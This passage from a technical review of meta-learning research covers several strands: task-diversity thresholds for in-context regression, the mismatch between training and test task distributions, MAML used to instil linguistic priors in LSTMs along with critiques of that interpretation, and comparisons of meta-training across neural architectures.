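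These findings are consistent if the threshold depends on the network and its training as well as on the tasks. Weight decay and small networks both limit specialisation and lower the threshold. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because widening Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer network didn't change the threshold. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that test error rises during training with few tasks and falls steadily with many. It places the boundary where test error is six times training error, which it describes as a rough estimate.

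### When more training tasks do not help

In these regression experiments, the training tasks and new tasks come from the same normal distribution. Letey and colleagues analysed linear attention when the two distributions differ, using regression tasks whose slopes vary more in some directions than in others. They derived the test error in the limit where the number of dimensions grows large and the numbers of examples and tasks grow in proportion. The error includes a misalignment term that depends on how the variation in the training tasks relates to that in the test tasks.

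Letey and colleagues compare this term with a simpler measure, $\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the covariance matrices of the slopes and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the slopes vary independently, this is the ratio of test variance to training variance, averaged over the slopes. It becomes large when the test tasks depend on slopes that hardly varied in training.

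More training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks came from the training distribution. For poorly aligned test tasks, adding training tasks could increase the error, sometimes throughout the range. A likely reason is that with more tasks the model learns more exactly which slopes usually matter, which increases the error if the test depends on other slopes. The misalignment measure also predicted how well ordinary nonlinear transformers performed on regression.

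Training on the test distribution isn't always best either. The simple measure illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a task has two slopes, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in the test tasks. Training on the same variances gives a misalignment of 1. Training on variances of 1.5 and 0.5, with the same total, gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1.8}{1.5} + \tfrac{0.2}{0.5}\right) = 0.8.$$

Training more on the less variable slope reduces the misalignment by more than training less on the other slope increases it. The full formula has other terms that also depend on the training distribution, so this calculation doesn't identify the best training mix.

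Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, examine tasks that use only some of the possible directions. With four slopes, for example, one group of training tasks might use the first and second and another the first and third. No training task combines the second and third, but such a task is within the span of the training tasks, meaning that adding training tasks together can produce it. They prove that fully trained linear attention handles any task in this span, including kinds that never occur in training. For tasks outside it, such as one that uses the fourth slope, the error grows with the angle between the task and the span.

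They also found that training on several groups with a shared direction, instead of one group that covers the same span evenly, shortened the early period in which the loss barely falls. In their analysis, the model learns the shared directions first and the others quickly afterwards. They saw the same speed-up in GPT-2. Diversity here means the number of groups, not tasks, so the result is not evidence about the threshold of Raventós and colleagues.

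The span of the training tasks also doesn't explain why that threshold is so high. Eight random tasks, each with eight slopes, almost certainly span every possible task, yet the eight-layer transformer needed more than 16,000 to learn the general method. It probably needed most of them because it was flexible enough to specialise in a smaller set.

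## Formal languages: an initialisation trained to carry a chosen prior

Researchers drew the regression tasks from a normal distribution because they knew the best predictor for it. Cognitive scientists have designed task distributions to give a network particular assumptions about language. People learn a grammar from far fewer sentences than a neural network needs, and linguists disagree about which assumptions make this possible. If meta-training can put chosen assumptions into a network, researchers can measure how much those assumptions help.

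The method has four steps:

1. Write the assumptions down as a prior, a rule that gives every possible language a probability.
2. Draw thousands of languages from the prior and generate examples of each.
3. Run MAML, treating each language as one task.
4. Test which new languages the network learns from few examples.

### Languages that differ in their syllables

McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, tried this on syllable structure. In the linguistic theory they used, every language has the same four rules: a syllable should start with a consonant, it should not end with one, and speakers should not insert or delete sounds. The rules often conflict, and languages differ in which rule takes priority. For example, given the input *kep*, which ends in a consonant, one language leaves it unchanged, another drops the last sound to give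 *ke*, and a third adds a vowel to give *ke.pa*.

The 24 possible rankings produce only eight mappings from inputs to outputs. Each language also has two to four consonants from a pool of 20, two to four vowels from a pool of 10, and one of each to insert. Combined with the eight mappings, these choices give about 239 million descriptions, some of which describe the same language. The 20,000 training languages cover less than 0.01% of them, but each of the eight mappings appears about 2,500 times.

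The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it can update or keep at each step. After 100 examples of a new language, the MAML-trained network gave exactly the right output for 98.8% of test inputs, compared with 6.5% for the same network with random starting values. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) say in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that the randomly initialised network needs roughly 20,000 examples to learn such a language.

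### Languages that break one assumption

To find out which assumptions the initialisation contained, McCoy and colleagues built languages that broke them one at a time. They counted the examples each network needed to reach 95% accuracy. The table shows how many times more examples a network needed when a language broke an assumption. In the last row, neither kind of language has a consistent ranking.

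| Assumption | MAML start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| The two rules about syllable shape are the ones from training | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| One ranking holds throughout the language | 97.1 | 3.6 |
| One set of rules holds throughout the language | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The initialisation strongly favours languages with a consistent ranking, but it can still learn others. If an ordinary language takes about 100 examples from the MAML start and 20,000 from a random one, the ratios imply about 10,000 and 72,000 for a language without a consistent ranking. MAML's advantage would fall from 200-fold to about sevenfold. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the language having a consistent ranking, but some of it comes from something more general.

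In another set of tests, McCoy and colleagues left one kind of example out of a language's training data. The MAML-trained network did well on words made entirely of sounds absent from that data. It could do this only if the initialisation already contained the division into consonants and vowels that all the training languages share. It also did well on words of five sounds after training on words of at most four. On words of six sounds, longer than any in meta-training, its accuracy was only 59%.

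McCoy and colleagues compared MAML only with random starting values, not with a network pre-trained on the same languages. Their tests therefore show that the initialisation contains useful assumptions, but not that MAML was necessary to put them there. Pre-training on the pooled languages could also teach a network which sounds are vowels, but it would probably struggle with the mappings, because the correct output for *kep* differs between languages, just as the correct output for a given input differs between sine-wave tasks.

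### A prior over formal languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used a much broader prior and did include a pre-training baseline. Their tasks are formal languages, which are sets of strings (for example AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on) that follow an abstract rule. Each rule combines a few basic operations. For example, recursion repeats a pattern either in sequence (ABAB) or nested inside itself (AABB), and synchrony makes one part of a string match another. Rules with fewer operations are more probable, so the prior favours simple languages.

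They used MAML to train an LSTM to predict each next symbol in strings from 25,000 languages, with 10 to 200 training strings per language. They then tested it on 56 languages that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used for an explicit Bayesian learner, a program that searches through symbolic definitions for the most probable one. The F-score combines the proportion of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language with the proportion of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces.

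A network with random starting values needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The MAML-trained network performed nearly as well as the Bayesian learner and took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

But the two learners had different priors. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's prior, 94.4% contained only one string, which made them poor training tasks. So they wrote a new set of operations, and the Bayesian program performed worse with these than with its own. The similar scores show that the network learns about as efficiently as a good Bayesian learner, but they don't show that it reproduces the prior behind its own training tasks.

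For the pre-training baseline, McCoy and Griffiths pooled all 25,000 languages into one dataset for next-symbol prediction. They report that this worked substantially worse than MAML. This is probably because the same opening symbols continue differently in different languages. A stronger baseline would learn a separate context for each language, as co-adaptation did for each recording session in the brain-stimulation study.

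McCoy and Griffiths also tested whether the choice of prior mattered, by removing either recursion or synchrony from the training languages. On eight test languages that require recursion but not synchrony, the network did much worse when recursion was removed, while removing synchrony did little harm. On eight languages that require both, removing either one made the network clearly worse. Which languages the network learns easily therefore depends on the operations in its training languages.

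### From formal languages to English

The next test used 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The formal languages had at most ten symbols, but the English text had 17,096 different words, so McCoy and Griffiths replaced the network's first and last layers with randomly initialised ones and kept the rest.

The MAML start gave a small but consistent gain, lowering perplexity from 19.75 to 19.66 (about 0.5%). Cohen's d is nevertheless 3.10, nearly four times the conventional threshold for a large effect, because results varied very little among the 40 training runs from each start.

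A prior should help more when data are scarce. In their preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that the largest gain was in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words, whose perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. The largest network, trained on half the text, had a drop in perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't support the conclusion that networks with such priors learn English rapidly. The figures support this objection, since even the largest gain is only about 11%.

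Removing operations also had less predictable effects on English. As expected, networks trained without recursion did worse on average on sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room", but so did networks trained without synchrony. McCoy and Griffiths had also expected synchrony to explain why the MAML-trained network predicted a sentence better right after an identical one, yet removing synchrony did not change this effect. They conclude that the method transfers the chosen assumptions reliably only within the family of languages used for meta-training.

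### Is the initialisation a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, while an initialisation is a single point. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data however long it runs. The MAML-trained network minimises its error on the new strings, and that objective does not include the prior.

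They tested this by training longer, for 55 passes through the data. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 passes with 10 strings and after 15 with 100. With the longer training, training error kept falling while error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

This rules out a prior that works regardless of training time, but not the weaker correspondence that Grant and colleagues proved for linear regression, in which the prior weakens with every step. In the earlier example of estimating a single number from one data point with a step size of 0.1, the starting value keeps a weight of $0.9^k$ after $k$ steps, which is 53% after 6 steps, 21% after 15 and 0.3% after 55. This reading predicts overfitting after long training. Well and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't cover LSTMs, and that nothing in MAML determines the right number of steps for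 a new language.

They also argue that the F-score hides failures, because it considers only the 25 most probable strings. They used the language in which $n$ A's are followed by $n$ B's (AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on) and checked, for every $n$ up to 1,000, whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right point. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, so it would be right for any $n$.

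| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | F-score | Largest $n$ with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The network counts well beyond its training strings, but it doesn't have the exact rule. Only about one in five million strings in this language has $n$ above 38, so the failure matters mainly for out-of-distribution evaluation. The range over which the network counts correctly hardly depends on the number of training strings and is widest after only ten. This suggests the ability to count came mostly from the initialisation.

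Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, similarly propose that MAML gives the network reusable mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple languages. To test this, they built 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity and meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the networks had absorbed the training prior, the second group should have learned simple languages less well, but the two groups performed about equally.

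Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language at a time. Training on a language that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise gave little or no benefit. Training on a language that requires more memory, such as strings with equal numbers of A's, B's and C's, helped at least as much as training on the 5,000 languages. Each single language still provided many tasks, because they assigned the symbols at random each time. With seven symbols available, three letters allow $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ versions, and no fixed function fits them all. The single-language training also tested each adapted network on longer strings than it had learned from, which rewards accurate counting. If the 5,000-language training did not do this, the difference could explain part of the result.

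Goodale and colleagues repeated the training with GRUs, a related type of recurrent network that, according to earlier work, can't learn to count without limit. The GRUs gained nothing from it. This fits the proposal, although the researchers did not look for counters inside the LSTMs.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a prior specifies both which languages are possible and how probable each one is. McCoy and Griffiths changed which languages were possible by removing operations, and the network's behaviour changed. Goodale and colleagues changed the probabilities, which made little difference. Ambiguous examples would directly test the effect of the probabilities. For instance, the strings A, AA and AAA fit both "any number of A's" and "one to three A's". If the initialisation acts as a prior, networks whose training favoured different rules should generalise differently from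 these three strings, and the difference should shrink as they receive more examples.

### The same tasks in different architectures

The GRU result suggests that the architecture limits what meta-training can put into an initialisation. McCoy and Griffiths likewise found that their method worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs. Bencomo and colleagues tested this more broadly by meta-training 430 networks of four types: LSTMs, transformers, convolutional networks and plain fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). They used Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that also learns the step size for each parameter, so their results don't fully isolate the effect of the starting values.

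Meta-training removed most of the differences in accuracy between architectures and input formats on a simple family of tasks, in which a network learns a logical rule about 16 objects with four features each. With five examples, accuracy after ordinary training from random initial weights ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on whether the input was an image or a list of features. After meta-training, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%.

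The results were more mixed on 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, where guessing gives 5%. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The random networks took 200 steps on each new task and the meta-trained ones took one.

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-trained on all training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
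| MLP | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

Bencomo and colleagues write that the gap between architectures narrows considerably, and the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer does fall, from 62 points to 5. But the gap between the best and worst architectures grows slightly, from 65 points to 69, because the LSTM remains far behind. The transformer's gain also depends more on the training alphabets than the convolutional network's does. When these were all ancient scripts, the transformer's accuracy fell by 34 points, while that of the convolutional network, whose design already suits images, fell by 5.

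The clearest failure came in modular arithmetic, where each task is to learn the remainder after dividing a number by some fixed $m$. When Bencomo and colleagues trained on odd values of $m$ up to 39 and tested on even values up to 40, the meta-trained networks had somewhat larger errors on the even values than on the odd ones, but still did far better than random networks. When they trained on values from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every architecture had a mean squared error below 0.3 on the training values and above 50 on the new ones.

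On these larger values, meta-training usually hurt performance. When all networks took one adaptation step, random networks had the lower error in 18 of 21 comparisons across architectures, input formats and numbers of examples. When the random networks took ten steps, they had the lower error in all 21. A meta-trained LSTM with 20 examples kept fitting curves that resembled those for the training values, although the examples clearly indicated a different curve.

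More data didn't correct this. With feature-list inputs, the LSTM's error was 99 with 20 examples and 113 with 100, even though the 100 examples covered every number in the range. A true prior would lose influence as examples accumulate, but these networks always take a single step. If that step follows the average error, five times as many examples need not move the parameters any further from the initialisation. Bencomo and colleagues had no pre-training baseline either, so we don't know whether pooled training on the small values would have done as much harm.
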